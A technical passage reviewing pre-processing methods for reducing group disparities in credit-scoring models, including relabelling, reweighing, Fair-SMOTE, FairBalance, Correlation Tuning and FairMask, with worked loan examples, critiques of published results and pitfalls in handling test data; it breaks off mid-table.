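Relabelling, which Kamiran and Calders call "massaging", changes recorded outcomes until the groups' rates match. It turns some of B's defaults into repayments and the same number of A's repayments into defaults, so the overall repayment rate stays the same. They wanted this because a bank may only be able to make a limited number of loans. The number of changes in each group is

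M = (gap in repayment rates) × n<sub>A</sub> × n<sub>B</sub> / n = 0.20 × 600 × 400 / 1,000 = 48.

After the repair, 432 of A's 600 borrowers and 288 of B's 400 have a "repaid" label. These are the same counts that reweighing produces, but relabelling reaches them by changing 96 individual records. It chooses them as follows:

1. Train a model on the original data and use it to score every borrower.
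2. Relabel as "repaid" the 48 defaulters in B with the highest scores.
3. Relabel as "defaulted" the 48 repayers in A with the lowest scores.
4. Train the final model on the changed data.

The method picks these borrowers because they are closest to the threshold, so changing their labels should reduce accuracy the least. Kamiran and Calders also thought that discrimination was most likely to have affected borderline cases. That assumption makes sense for one of their main examples, an employment bureau with records of whom companies hired, since an employer may well have rejected a borderline candidate out of prejudice. It is harder to justify for loans, because the 48 members of B whose labels change did default, and a model trained on the repaired data learns to predict that people like them will repay.

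Kamiran and Calders also proved how much accuracy equal approval rates must cost. If a model predicts perfectly and the lender wants to keep the total number of approvals fixed, then

loss of accuracy = 2 × (share of borrowers in A) × (share in B) × (reduction in the approval gap).

In the example this is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.20 = 9.6 points, which matches the 96 changed labels per 1,000 borrowers. A lender that can make more loans would lose only 8 points by also approving 80 of B's defaulters.

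Real models make mistakes, so changing a decision sometimes corrects a mistake. If the lender changes decisions at random within each group, the loss in accuracy is multiplied by 2 × accuracy − 1. The model in the first section is 75% accurate and has the same 20-point gap, so it would lose 4.8 points of accuracy. Changing borderline decisions first should reduce accuracy even less, because the model is most likely to have got those wrong.

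### Deleting and duplicating rows

For learning algorithms that cannot use weights, Kamiran and Calders resample the rows until each combination of group and outcome is the size it would be if group and outcome were unrelated. The sizes are again 432, 168, 288 and 112. Uniform sampling draws the rows at random with replacement, so it is a noisier version of reweighing.

Preferential sampling uses the scores from a first model, as relabelling does. In group B, it deletes the 48 defaulters with the highest scores and duplicates the 48 repayers with the lowest. In group A, it deletes the 48 repayers with the lowest scores and duplicates the 48 defaulters with the highest. Every remaining label is true, but near the threshold the training data now contain too many repayers from B and too many defaulters from A.

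On Adult Income, preferential sampling cut a decision tree's gap between men and women from 16.5 points to 3.3, while accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%. Predicting a low income for everyone would be right 76.3% of the time, so the repair removed nearly a fifth of the tree's advantage over that rule. Kamiran and Calders repaired only the training data and measured these results on unrepaired records.

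Relabelling and preferential sampling generally balanced accuracy and the gap better than reweighing and uniform sampling did, probably because they focus on cases near the threshold, where a small change in a score can reverse a decision. The effect also depended on the model. Kamiran and Calders relabelled the data and then trained models that classify each person by their nearest neighbours, the most similar people in the training data. As they raised the number of neighbours from 1 to 19, both accuracy and the remaining gap increased. Averaging over more people makes a model less sensitive to a few changed labels, which reduces the effect of both errors and repairs.

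### Balancing outcomes within each group

The repairs by Kamiran and Calders aim for equal approval rates. In *FairBalance*, Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies (2021) aimed instead for equalized odds, which a perfect model always meets. They assumed that the recorded outcomes are correct, so they avoided changing labels or features.

FairBalance weights each row by the size of its group divided by the number of people in the group with the same outcome:

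w(g, y) = n<sub>g</sub> / n<sub>g,y</sub>.

Only the proportions between the weights matter, so the table halves them to make them easier to compare with reweighing.

| | Reweighing | FairBalance (halved) |
|---|---|---|
| A, repaid | 0.9 | 0.625 |
| A, defaulted | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| B, repaid | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| B, defaulted | 0.7 | 1.25 |
| Weighted repayment rate, both groups | 72% | 50% |

Yu and colleagues proved that equalized odds requires the same weighted repayment rate in every group. Reweighing and FairBalance both meet this condition. FairBalance sets the rate to exactly 50%, which gives an additional guarantee. The proof uses the fact that a fitted logistic regression has errors that cancel out. If they cancel within each group, then

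w<sub>1</sub> × (sum of 1 − score over repayers) = w<sub>0</sub> × (sum of scores over defaulters),

where w<sub>1</sub> and w<sub>0</sub> are the weights of the group's repayers and defaulters. FairBalance gives the two sets of people equal total weight, so the equation simplifies to

average score of repayers + average score of defaulters = 1.

This sum is the same in every group, so the average odds difference is zero when calculated from the scores. But the average scores of repayers and defaulters can still differ between groups. If repayers average 0.8 and defaulters 0.2 in group A, while repayers average 0.6 and defaulters 0.4 in group B, both sums are 1, but repayers in group B are worse off. For the difference to be zero, the errors must also cancel within each group. A logistic regression ensures this if it uses group membership as an input, but may not otherwise.

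The guarantee also covers only average scores on the training data, whereas applicants care about decisions. Yu and colleagues compared four groups, defined by sex and age, in the Taiwanese credit card data. Among clients who did not default, FairBalance reduced the largest gap between groups in average scores from 0.08 to 0.02, but the largest gap in approval rates at a threshold of 0.5 rose from 0.04 to 0.17. Accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.69. Reweighing lowered the same approval gap to 0.01 and left accuracy at 0.81, although its inventors did not design it for equalized odds.

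The 0.5 threshold probably explains most of this. About 78% of the Taiwanese clients did not default, so an ordinary model gives most of them scores well above 0.5 and approves nearly all good payers in every group. FairBalance trains the model as if half the clients had defaulted. This lowers the scores and puts many more clients close to 0.5, where small differences between groups affect many decisions. AUC stayed at 0.72, so the model still ranked clients about as well as before. A lender that uses FairBalance should therefore choose a new threshold.

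In the running example, if the model uses the group as an input, a score of 0.5 after FairBalance corresponds to a true chance of repayment of 80% in A and 60% in B, which are the groups' base rates. FairBalance therefore also results in different standards for the two groups, even though its stated goal is equal error rates.

### Adding synthetic borrowers

A lender can also create more examples of rare combinations of group and outcome, instead of weighting them more heavily. A popular technique called SMOTE (Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique) adds examples of the rarer outcome by building new rows from existing rows and their close neighbours. But it ignores group membership, so it can widen the gap between groups. *Bias in Machine Learning Software* (Chakraborty, Majumder and Menzies, 2021) tested this on the Adult Income dataset, where 86% of the people with high incomes are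 men, so most of the new high-income rows resemble men. SMOTE and three other ways of balancing outcomes all increased the gap in true positive rates between men and women, from 0.24 to between 0.34 and 0.37.

Fair-SMOTE divides the training data into four subgroups by group and outcome, then adds synthetic rows to the three smaller subgroups until all four are the same size. In the running example, the largest subgroup is A's 480 repayers, so Fair-SMOTE would add 360 defaulters to A, and 240 repayers and 320 defaulters to B. The table would grow from 1,000 rows to 1,920, nearly half of them synthetic.

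To create a row, the algorithm picks a random borrower p from the subgroup and finds the two most similar borrowers in it, c₁ and c₂. It then fills in each column according to its type:

- For a number such as income, it uses p + 0.8 × (c₁ − c₂) with a probability of 0.8, and otherwise copies p's value.
- For a yes-or-no feature, it picks at random from the values of p, c₁ and c₂ with a probability of 0.8, and otherwise copies p's value.
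- For a text category, it always picks at random from the three values.

Suppose p earns 40 and owes 10, c₁ earns 45 and owes 12, and c₂ earns 42 and owes 9. If the algorithm changes both columns, the new borrower earns 40 + 0.8 × 3 = 42.4 and owes 10 + 0.8 × 3 = 12.4. Chakraborty and colleagues argue that changing every column by the same factor preserves the relationships between features. However, their pseudocode makes a separate random draw for each column, so with two numerical columns there is a 32% chance that only one changes. The method therefore preserves those relationships only in part.

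Fair-SMOTE produces the same 50% repayment rate as FairBalance and makes the groups equal in size, but its extra rows make it much slower. In tests by Yu and colleagues on the Taiwanese data, Fair-SMOTE took 612 seconds and FairBalance took less than one second.

Later researchers replaced the simple rule for creating rows with generative models, which learn the patterns in a data set and draw new rows from them. Joshi and Kumar's FairGenerate (2024) combines this with a step that removes rows with supposedly biased labels. However, adding rows to balance one protected attribute can widen the gap for another. In *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical*, Xiao, Xue and colleagues (2025) repaired data for one attribute, such as sex, then measured the gaps for a second, such as race. Fair-SMOTE increased the approval gap for the second attribute by 97% on average, and FairGenerate by 111%. Methods that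 did not add rows left that gap almost unchanged.

### Does the flip test find biased labels?

After balancing the data, Fair-SMOTE trains a logistic regression, switches each person's protected attribute, and deletes any row whose prediction changes. Chakraborty and colleagues call this "situation testing", after a legal technique in which two similar people, such as a man and a woman, apply for the same job. They also ran the test on unbalanced data, where 6% of rows failed in German Credit, 6% in the Taiwanese data and 17% in Home Credit, a set of loan applications. They concluded that these rows had biased labels.

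The test compares two predictions by a model and does not use the label, so it can only show how the model uses the protected attribute. For example, two borrowers from B might both have repaid their loans. The first borrower's record is correct, but the model scores her 0.48 as a member of B and 0.52 as a member of A, so her prediction changes and the test removes her. A clerk recorded the second borrower as a default by mistake. The model scores him 0.20 as a member of B and 0.24 as a member of A, so both predictions are "default" and his false label stays in the data.

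In a logistic regression, switching the protected attribute shifts everyone's log-odds by the same amount, so a row fails the test only if it is close enough to the threshold for that shift to carry it across. If the model gives the attribute no weight, every row passes, however many labels are wrong. The test also leaves proxies such as postcode unchanged, so every row passes even if the model discriminates entirely through them. In Fair-SMOTE, many of the rows are synthetic, so no loan officer or clerk recorded an outcome for them.

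Luong and colleagues had earlier used a version of situation testing that compares the labels, or recorded outcomes, of similar people in the two groups. If B's members default more often than members of A with nearly identical records, B's labels may be biased, although the difference could also come from something the lender did not record.

When Yu and colleagues deleted the rows that failed the flip test but skipped the balancing step, equalized odds improved on only one of eight data sets, and only slightly. On German Credit, the average odds gap, calculated from scores, fell from 0.18 to 0.17, while FairBalance reduced it to 0.09. Combining the flip test with FairBalance gave no consistent benefit. The balancing step therefore probably accounts for most of Fair-SMOTE's improvement in fairness.

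### Rewriting features and labels together

Two older methods treat repair as an optimization problem. Calmon and colleagues introduced optimized pre-processing in 2017. It replaces each person's features and label at random, using probabilities that depend on the person's group, features and original label. The method chooses those probabilities to

minimize the distance between the new and the original distribution of features and labels,

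subject to two limits. The share of each group with a favourable label must be within a tolerance ε of a chosen target, and the expected change to any person's record must not exceed a limit c. The lender decides how much each change counts. Moving someone up one income bracket might cost little, for example, while moving them up three could be forbidden.

The method's main advantage over relabelling is that it limits how much each record can change, whereas relabelling can alter a record without checking how implausible the result is. On the Adult Income dataset, the method mainly increased high-income predictions for well-educated older women and for younger women with eight years of schooling. But it needs a probability for every possible replacement of every combination of values, so it is practical only for a few features with a few categories each.

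Learned fair representations, which Zemel and colleagues proposed in 2013, replace an applicant's features with a description in terms of typical applicants, or prototypes. An applicant might be 70% like prototype 1, 20% like prototype 2 and 10% like prototype 3, depending on how close the original features are to each. The method learns the prototypes by minimizing

L = a × L<sub>group</sub> + b × L<sub>features</sub> + c × L<sub>label</sub>.

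L<sub>group</sub> adds up the differences between A's and B's average similarity to each prototype. L<sub>features</sub> measures how badly the new description reproduces the original features, and L<sub>label</sub> measures how badly it predicts the outcome. The lender chooses the weights a, b and c.

The method predicts repayment with a weighted average of scores attached to the prototypes, so both groups have the same average predicted chance of repayment if L<sub>group</sub> is zero. Approval rates can still differ, because the groups may have different shares of applicants above the threshold. A more flexible model trained on the new descriptions might also find combinations of similarities that reveal the group.

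### Searching for better weights

The formulas for reweighing and FairBalance don't depend on the model the lender will train. In *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) searched for weights that suit a particular model. As in reweighing, everyone in the same group with the same outcome gets the same weight, so one yes-or-no protected attribute requires four weights and two require eight.

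The genetic algorithm starts with 20 random sets of weights between 0 and 2. It trains a model with each set and measures how well it predicts and how fair it is, using cross-validation within the training data. It combines and randomly alters the better sets to produce 20 new ones, keeps the best 20 of all 40, and repeats until it has tried 1,000 sets. This produces a range of models, some more accurate and some fairer.

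Saini and colleagues compared these evolved weights with equal weights and with Kamiran and Calders' weights, using random forests on 11 data sets. They scored each method by the range and quality of its trade-offs between fairness and prediction. When they measured fairness by approval rates and prediction by accuracy, the evolved weights beat both alternatives on ten data sets, including German Credit. When they measured fairness by whether the model missed people with the favourable outcome at similar rates across groups, the evolved weights beat both on only two data sets, and German Credit showed no significant difference. Overall, Kamiran and Calders' weights were not significantly better than equal weights on either fairness measure.

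The comparison gives the evolved weights an advantage because they supply 1,000 different settings, which naturally cover a wider range of trade-offs than the alternatives' one setting with 1,000 random seeds. Saini and colleagues also selected the best models by their scores on the test data, which favours models that scored well by chance. A lender has to choose one set of weights before it knows how new borrowers will behave, so it should expect a smaller benefit.

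Some of the apparent gains in fairness may also do little to help applicants. Saini and colleagues point out that a model can narrow the gap in approval rates by making outcomes worse for everyone. For example, the gap would be zero if a lender refused every applicant.

### Changing the recorded group

Correlation Tuning, proposed by Xiao and colleagues, takes some borrowers from the advantaged group who have a favourable outcome and records them as members of the disadvantaged group. It leaves their outcomes and other features unchanged. Xiao and colleagues prefer this to adding rows or changing labels because it does not disturb the relationship between the other features and the outcome.

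They measure the link between group and outcome by the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables:

φ = (A repaid × B defaulted − A defaulted × B repaid) / √(n<sub>A</sub> × n<sub>B</sub> × n<sub>repaid</sub> × n<sub>defaulted</sub>).

In the running example, φ is 0.22. To bring it to zero, the lender must move

k = (480 × 160 − 120 × 240) / (160 + 120) = 171

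of A's repayers to B, choosing them at random. A then has 309 repayers and 120 defaulters, and B has 411 repayers and 160 defaulters, so both groups have a repayment rate of 72%. This takes 171 changes, compared with 96 for relabelling, and 30% of the people now recorded as members of B actually belong to A.

The method changes only the group column, so it has no effect if the lender trains the model without that protected attribute. If the model does use the column, it learns to give applicants from B a bonus based partly on the records of people from A. In the example with two income levels, it would predict that 92% of B's members with high incomes repay, when only 80% did.

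A second version of the method searches for the share of people to move that minimizes the sum of five terms, rather than aiming for a correlation of zero. The terms are one minus F1, one minus accuracy, and the gaps in approval rates, average odds and true positive rates. The search can compensate for proxies by making the link between B and repayment stronger than zero correlation would require.

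Xiao and colleagues tested both versions with six kinds of model on ten tasks. On average, the second version reduced the approval gap by 47% (0.049 in absolute terms), the average odds gap by 58% (0.052) and the gap in true positive rates by 51% (0.060), with little effect on accuracy.

The gains were smaller on the Taiwanese data, the only lending records in the test. With logistic regression, the approval gap by sex fell from 0.03 to 0.02 and the gap by age from 0.04 to 0.01, while accuracy stayed at 0.81. The gap by sex fell by a third, but this affects only about one approval in a hundred.

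The published results for two other models, XGBoost and LightGBM, were probably swapped between the Taiwanese data and COMPAS, the data set of criminal defendants. Their accuracy is listed as about 0.67 on the Taiwanese data, where the other four models reach at least 0.80, and as 0.81 and 0.82 on COMPAS, where the others reach 0.65 to 0.68. As published, the results show a much larger improvement for these two models on the Taiwanese data, with the approval gap by sex falling from 0.17 to 0.03 or 0.04. If the rows were swapped, their gap on the Taiwanese data was 0.03 both before and after the repair.

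Xiao and colleagues also report that Correlation Tuning raised the disadvantaged group's true positive rate by 15% to 17% on average, which they interpret as more favourable decisions for that group. On the Taiwanese data, with sex as the protected attribute, the logistic regression's rate rose from 0.20 to 0.22. The positive class there must be default, so the increase means that the model caught slightly more of the group's defaulters, not that more of its good payers got credit. If the positive class were repayment, the model would be refusing about four in five good payers, and it could not be 81% accurate when 78% of clients are good payers.

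## Which changes may be made to the test data?

A lender tests a model on past borrowers whose records it did not use in training. These borrowers stand in for future applicants, so the lender should treat their data exactly as it will treat an applicant's. It may repair the incomes in the test data, because it will know an applicant's income when it decides and can repair it the same way. It should not change whether the borrowers repaid or give some of them more weight than others, because it cannot make those changes for applicants.

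A feature repair is part of the model, so the lender must also apply it to test rows and new applicants. Weights, changed labels and extra rows are used just to fit the model, so they belong only in the training data.

| What the repair changes | Training data | Test data | New applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | Fit the transformation and apply it | Apply the same transformation | Apply the same transformation |
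| Weights | Use them | Count every row once | Nothing to change |
| Labels | Change them | Keep the recorded outcomes | Outcome not yet known |
| Number of rows | Add, copy or delete rows | Keep the real rows | Nothing to change |
| Recorded group | Change it | Keep the real group | Keep the real group |

The rules for test data should also apply to any data the lender uses to choose a threshold or compare models. In cross-validation, which splits the data several times, the lender has to fit the repair again on the training part of each split.

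### Training on repaired incomes and scoring raw ones

In the earlier income example, group B's incomes are 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 thousand dollars, and group A's are 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90. Full repair changes both sets to 25, 37.5, 50, 62.5 and 75. Suppose the three best-paid people in each group repaid their loans, and a decision tree learns to approve repaired incomes above 43.75, halfway between 37.5 and 50. If the lender also repairs the incomes it scores, it approves those three people in each group and makes no mistakes.

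If the lender enters raw incomes instead of repaired ones, it approves two members of B and four of A, so the approval ratio falls from 1 to 0.5. It refuses the member of B who earns 40 and repaid, and approves the member of A who earns 45 and defaulted. The rule becomes a single cut-off on raw income, which the lender could have used without any repair.

Training a model on transformed data but testing it on untransformed data makes a repair look worse than it is, because the test would show lower accuracy and little or no gain in fairness. The manual for MathWorks' *disparateImpactRemover*, a version of rank repair for the programming language MATLAB, warns that predictions will be inaccurate unless users transform new data too.

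### Repairing one applicant at a time

A new applicant arrives alone, so the lender needs a stored version of the ranks:

1. From the training data, save each group's incomes at a fixed set of ranks, and the median across groups at each rank.
2. Find the two saved incomes in the applicant's own group that lie on either side of the applicant's income.
3. Work out how far the applicant is between them, and go equally far between the two corresponding medians.

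For example, if a new member of B earns 44, that income is 40% of the way from 40 to 50. The repaired income is 40% of the way from 50 to 62.5, which is 55. A member of A with the same income gets a repaired income of 36.7. The lender must know each applicant's group to make these repairs, which can create legal problems.

A member of B who earns 80 is above B's training range, which ends at 60. The repair raises an income of 60 to 75, so the lender could cap this person's repaired income at 75, which treats them like someone who earns 60. Or it could add the same 15 to get 95, but that adjustment would be based on a single borrower. The choice hardly matters for a decision tree, which treats all incomes above its highest cut-off alike, but it matters more for a logistic regression, whose score keeps changing as income rises.

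If a group has n members in the training data and its income distribution has not changed since, the probability that a new member's income falls outside the group's training range is about 2/(n + 1). That is 4% for a group of 50 and 0.04% for a group of 5,000.

Ranks are also unreliable in small groups. With 50 members, the estimated rank of someone in the middle of the group has a standard error of about seven percentile points, compared with 0.7 for 5,000 members. MathWorks uses at most 100 ranks, or fewer if the smallest group has fewer than 100 members. A lender can merge small groups, but this assumes that their incomes have similar distributions. The lender also needs a rule for applicants from groups that do not appear in the training data.

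Even a correctly applied repair may leave large gaps between groups. In MathWorks' example with US census data, a repair for race reduced accuracy on the test data from 80.2% to 79.6%. The rate of high-income predictions for American Indian and Eskimo people rose from 0.42 to 0.93 times the rate for White people, but for Black people it rose only from 0.61 to 0.67. The remaining gap may come from combinations of columns, which MathWorks' function does not repair, or from columns with many tied values, such as capital gains.

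### Ranking the test data against itself

Some software computes new ranks for each data set it receives, so a decision can depend on who else applied that week. Suppose three members of B who earn 40, 50 and 60 apply in the same week as three members of A who earn 45, 60 and 75. If the software ranks them only against that week's applicants from their own group, the lowest earner in each group gets a repaired income of 42.5, and the decision tree refuses both. With the stored ranks, the member of B who earns 40 would get a repaired income of 50 and receive a loan.

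Ranking test borrowers against each other within each group makes each repaired feature match between the groups almost automatically, and it hides changes over time. If B's incomes have fallen since the lender collected its training data, stored ranks will give B's new applicants lower repaired incomes, but a test that ranks those applicants against each other will not show this. Ranking the training and test data together is a milder form of the same error, because the test borrowers still affect their own ranks. Neither version uses the test outcomes, so both probably distort measured fairness more than measured accuracy. In a large random test set, both effects should be small.

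It is unclear whether the best-known experiments avoided this problem. Feldman and colleagues describe making repaired versions of each data set, which suggests that they ranked the training and test rows together, but they do not say whether they computed the ranks from the training rows alone. They did measure accuracy against the original labels.

AIF360's version of the repair, the disparate impact remover, cannot store ranks. Its paper, *AI Fairness 360* (2018), describes all the toolkit's techniques as working much like those in scikit-learn, a Python library that separates learning a transformation ("fit") from applying it ("transform"). The documentation lists both methods for the remover, but the source code defines only a combined method, which computes the repair from whatever data it receives and saves nothing. The documentation also warns that test data gets the same transformation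 only if each group's features have the same distribution as in the training data. This condition roughly holds for a large random split but cannot hold for a single applicant.

An early version of AIF360's *Medical Expenditure Tutorial* predicts who will need a lot of medical care. It learns how to scale the features from the training data and reuses that scaling, but it repairs the training, validation and test sets separately. It handles reweighing correctly, however, by testing the reweighed model on unaltered test data.

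The tutorial concludes that the disparate impact remover left the model "quite unfair", but this result is poor evidence about the repair because it also depends on a coding error. The code uses the validation data to search for the best threshold, but then applies the last one it tried, 0.75, to the test data.

Other libraries differ in whether they reuse the ranks from the training data, which users could easily miss. Holistic AI's *Source code for holisticai.bias.mitigation.preprocessing.disparate_impact_remover* has separate "fit" and "transform" methods, but "fit" does nothing and "transform" computes new ranks each time. MATLAB's function and a small student-built library, described in fairlib's *Disparate Impact Remover*, learn the ranks from the training data and reuse them. Users can check this by repairing one borrower's record alone and then as part of a larger batch. If the two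 results differ, the software has not stored the ranks.

### Copied borrowers and altered outcomes

Methods that add rows can contaminate the test data if the lender splits the data afterwards. Suppose 4% of 1,000 borrowers defaulted, and the lender balances the outcomes by including each of the 40 defaulters 24 times. If it then puts a random 80% of the rows in the training set, more than 99% of the defaulters will have copies in both the training and test sets. A model that has merely memorized its training data will identify almost every defaulter in the test set, but may fail to identify new ones.

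Synthetic rows cause a similar problem. In the earlier Fair-SMOTE example, the synthetic borrower closely resembles a real one and has the same label. If one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a model that relies on similarity between borrowers can easily predict the test label. The lender should therefore split the data first and add synthetic rows only to the training set.

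Changing the test labels can make a repair appear to cost nothing. In the running example, relabelling changes 96 of the 1,000 outcomes. A model that predicted the new labels perfectly would be 100% accurate on a relabelled test set, but wrong about those 96 borrowers in reality. With the profit and loss figures used earlier, the lender would expect to make 72,000 dollars and earn 48,000. (Whether to correct test labels that are themselves biased is a separate question.)

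Applying the reweighing weights to the test set can make a model pass the 80 percent rule without changing any of its decisions. The model in the first section has an approval ratio of 0.73, which fails the rule. With the weights, its approval rates are 72% for A and 60% for B, so the ratio rises to 0.83 and the model passes.

Weights that correct for how researchers drew a sample may be applied to the test data, because they make it more like the real population. MathWorks uses census weights of this kind in its fairness calculations.

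### Replacing the protected attribute when deciding

Some repairs change only the data that the model uses to make decisions, not the training data. *FairMask* (Peng, Chakraborty and Menzies, 2021) starts with an ordinary model that uses the protected attribute, then trains a second model to predict that attribute from the other features. When someone applies, it replaces their actual group with the predicted one. For example, a woman whose working hours and other features resemble those of most men in the data gets the score a man with the same features would get.

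The decision then depends only on the other features, so changing an applicant's recorded sex can never change the result. But the other features can still act as proxies. In the earlier example with two income levels, the second model would predict A for everyone with a high income and B for everyone with a low one. The first model would then give high-income applicants an 87% chance of repaying and low-income applicants a 53% chance, and the gap between the groups' average scores would shrink from 20 points to 17. Leaving out group membership would reduce it to 15. FairMask does worse here because it gives low-income members of B the lower score that the model had learned for their group.

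Peng and colleagues tested FairMask with random forests on 20 random splits of each data set. As a baseline, they randomly shuffled the protected attribute. They rightly measured fairness with people's real groups, since the predicted groups would not show how the real ones fare. The table gives the median results for sex on the two credit data sets, with gaps in percentage points.

| | Accuracy | Gap in positive predictions | Gap in true positive rate |
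|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, original | 70% | 11 | 7 |
| German Credit, shuffled | 67% | 8 | 1 |
| German Credit, FairMask | 70% | 8 | 4 |
| Taiwanese data, original | 82% | 2 | 2 |
| Taiwanese data, shuffled | 81% | 2 | 2 |
| Taiwanese data, FairMask | 82% | 2 | 0 |

On German Credit, FairMask kept accuracy at 70%, but approving everyone would be about as accurate, since around 70% of the loans are good. Shuffling narrowed the gaps at least as much but lowered accuracy by three points. The Taiwanese data had little gap to remove. Much of FairMask's benefit therefore seems to come from ignoring the real attribute rather than from predicting it. Peng and colleagues did not include a model trained without the attribute, which would have been the natural comparison.

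Their comparison with reweighing also looks unreliable. They report that reweighing reduced accuracy on the Taiwanese data to 42%, whereas Yu and colleagues found that it left accuracy at 81%.

A lender that uses FairMask can decide on an application without knowing the applicant's group. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the lender still needs to collect that information to measure fairness and to retrain the two models.

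### Changing one group's features for a fixed model

A lender may also have bought a credit score that it cannot retrain. Wang, Ustun and Calmon (2019), in *Repairing without Retraining*, give the example of a bank that enters a new market and finds that its score works badly for customers over 60. Their method changes the features of the disadvantaged group only:

decision = h(T(x)) for the disadvantaged group, and h(x) for everyone else,

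where h is the fixed model and T is the repair. Rank repair would move both groups towards a midpoint, but this method aims to improve results for one group without making them worse for the other.

To find T, the lender needs a sample of people from the population it now serves, with their groups and outcomes. The method gives each member of the disadvantaged group a weight, initially 1, and changes the weights in small steps to narrow the chosen gap. For a gap in approval rates, each step is

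new weight = old weight × [1 + ε × (person's score − group's average score)],

where ε is the size of the step. People with high scores gain weight. The method draws a new sample with these weights and repeats the process until the gap stops shrinking. It then uses optimal transport to find the smallest changes that turn the group's original features into those of the final sample.

Wang and colleagues use weights only to help design the repair, so the weights do not distort the test. They used 30% of each data set to train the model, 50% to find the repair and 20% to test both. On Adult Income, the original model predicted a high income for 13% of women and 30% of men. The repair raised the women's rate to 31%, but the AUC among women fell from 0.895 to 0.758. When they instead equalized the share of high earners the model missed between women and men, women's AUC fell only to 0.880.

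Wang and colleagues call the effect on accuracy minor, which fits the second result much better than the first. To equalize the rates of high-income predictions, the repair had to change many women's records considerably. In the target sample, 39% of women were married, compared with 18% in the original data, and 13% had a master's degree or doctorate, compared with 6%.

The method cannot always close the gap. Wang and colleagues proved that if a gap remains even with the best possible distribution of features, people with the same features must have different chances of a good outcome depending on their group. Changing the features alone cannot remove that difference.

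The repair is also partly random, so the same person could get a different answer by applying again. Wang and colleagues warn that this may make the repair impractical for loans. If each application had an independent 30% chance of approval, someone who applied five times would have an 83% chance of at least one approval. A lender could prevent this by storing one random draw per person, but two people with identical records could still get different decisions.

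## What happens to recall, precision and F1?

Repair can change recall, precision and F1 by making the model better or worse at ranking applicants by risk, or by changing how many applicants the lender approves. These effects are easy to confuse because most studies report the measures at a single threshold, usually 0.5. All three measures also depend on which outcome a study counts as positive.

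### One set of decisions, two F1 scores

The model in the running example approves 670 of 1,000 borrowers, 570 of whom repaid. The table shows how those decisions score with repayment as the positive class and then with default, compared with making no selection.

| | Precision (repayment) | Recall (repayment) | F1 (repayment) | Precision (default) | Recall (default) | F1 (default) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
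| Model | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Approve everyone | 0.72 | 1 | 0.84 | undefined | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse everyone | undefined | 0 | 0 | 0.28 | 1 | 0.44 |

*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) warns that swapping the classes can change F1 by any amount. The reason is that F1 does not count true negatives, as its formula shows:

F1 = 2 × TP / (actual positives + predicted positives).

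A model that predicts the positive class for everyone has a precision equal to the base rate p and an F1 of 2p / (1 + p), a special case of a formula in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022). Its F1 is 0.84 when 72% of borrowers are in the positive class and 0.08 when 4% are. An F1 of 0.82 is therefore unimpressive if the positive class is repayment, which is common, but 0.59 is a fair result if the positive class is default, which is rare.

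Approving one more applicant with a chance q of repaying adds an average of 2q to the numerator of the F1 formula and 1 to the denominator, so F1 rises whenever q is more than half the current F1. A lender with an F1 of 0.82 could therefore raise it by approving someone with a 42% chance of repaying. With the profit and loss figures used earlier, that loan would lose 190 dollars on average.

### Fewer approvals or worse ranking

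Suppose the lender keeps the same scores but raises its threshold, so that it approves 500 borrowers, of whom 450 repay. Suppose another lender still approves 670 borrowers, but a repair has made its scores less informative, and only 540 of those borrowers repay.

| | Accuracy | Precision (repayment) | Recall (repayment) | F1 (repayment) | F1 (default) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, 670 approved | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
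| Same scores, 500 approved | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Worse scores, 670 approved | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.49 |

Accuracy falls by about the same amount in both cases, but only the second lender, whose scores are worse, has lost information about its borrowers. The first lender could undo the change by lowering its threshold. It may not want to, because it would earn $25,000 with the higher threshold, compared with $17,000 for the original model and $2,000 for the second lender.

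Real repairs produce both patterns. In *Reranking individuals*, Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024) applied several of AIF360's methods to neural networks on five public data sets, none of them about lending. Two of their pre-processing results show the contrast. One comes from rank repair on Dutch census data, where the task is to predict who has a high-level occupation. The other comes from learned fair representations, the prototype-based method, on Adult Income.

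| | AUC | Accuracy | Share predicted positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch census, no repair | 0.887 | 81.2% | 41.6% |
| Dutch census, rank repair | 0.887 | 78.6% | 58.6% |
| Adult Income, no repair | 0.843 | 80.6% | 24.7% |
| Adult Income, learned fair representations | 0.623 | 76.6% | 0.5% |

On the Dutch data, the repaired model put people in almost the same order as before, so the fall in accuracy came from the larger number of positive predictions. On Adult Income, the repaired model ranked people within each sex no better than chance. Its accuracy fell by only four points because it predicted a low income for nearly everyone, and about 76% of people in the data have one. Accuracy fell by similar amounts on the two datasets, so it doesn't show this difference in ranking.

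### Fair-SMOTE on three credit data sets

Fair-SMOTE, which adds synthetic borrowers until every combination of group and outcome is equally common, has some of the most optimistic published results. In 2021, Chakraborty and colleagues reported that it reduced bias about as well as two other methods and "consistently gives higher recall and F1 score". The first, optimized pre-processing, randomly rewrites features and labels within set limits. The second, Fairway, is an earlier method from the same research group that searches for training settings that reduce bias.

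The table gives their results for logistic regression with sex as the protected attribute. Each figure is the median of ten runs on unaltered test data. "False alarm rate" is another name for false positive rate.

| | Recall | False alarm rate | Precision | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **German Credit** | | | | | |
| No repair | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Optimized pre-processing | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
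| Fairway | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Fair-SMOTE | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| **Taiwanese card data** | | | | | |
| No repair | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| Optimized pre-processing | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Fairway | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Fair-SMOTE | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| **Home Credit** | | | | | |
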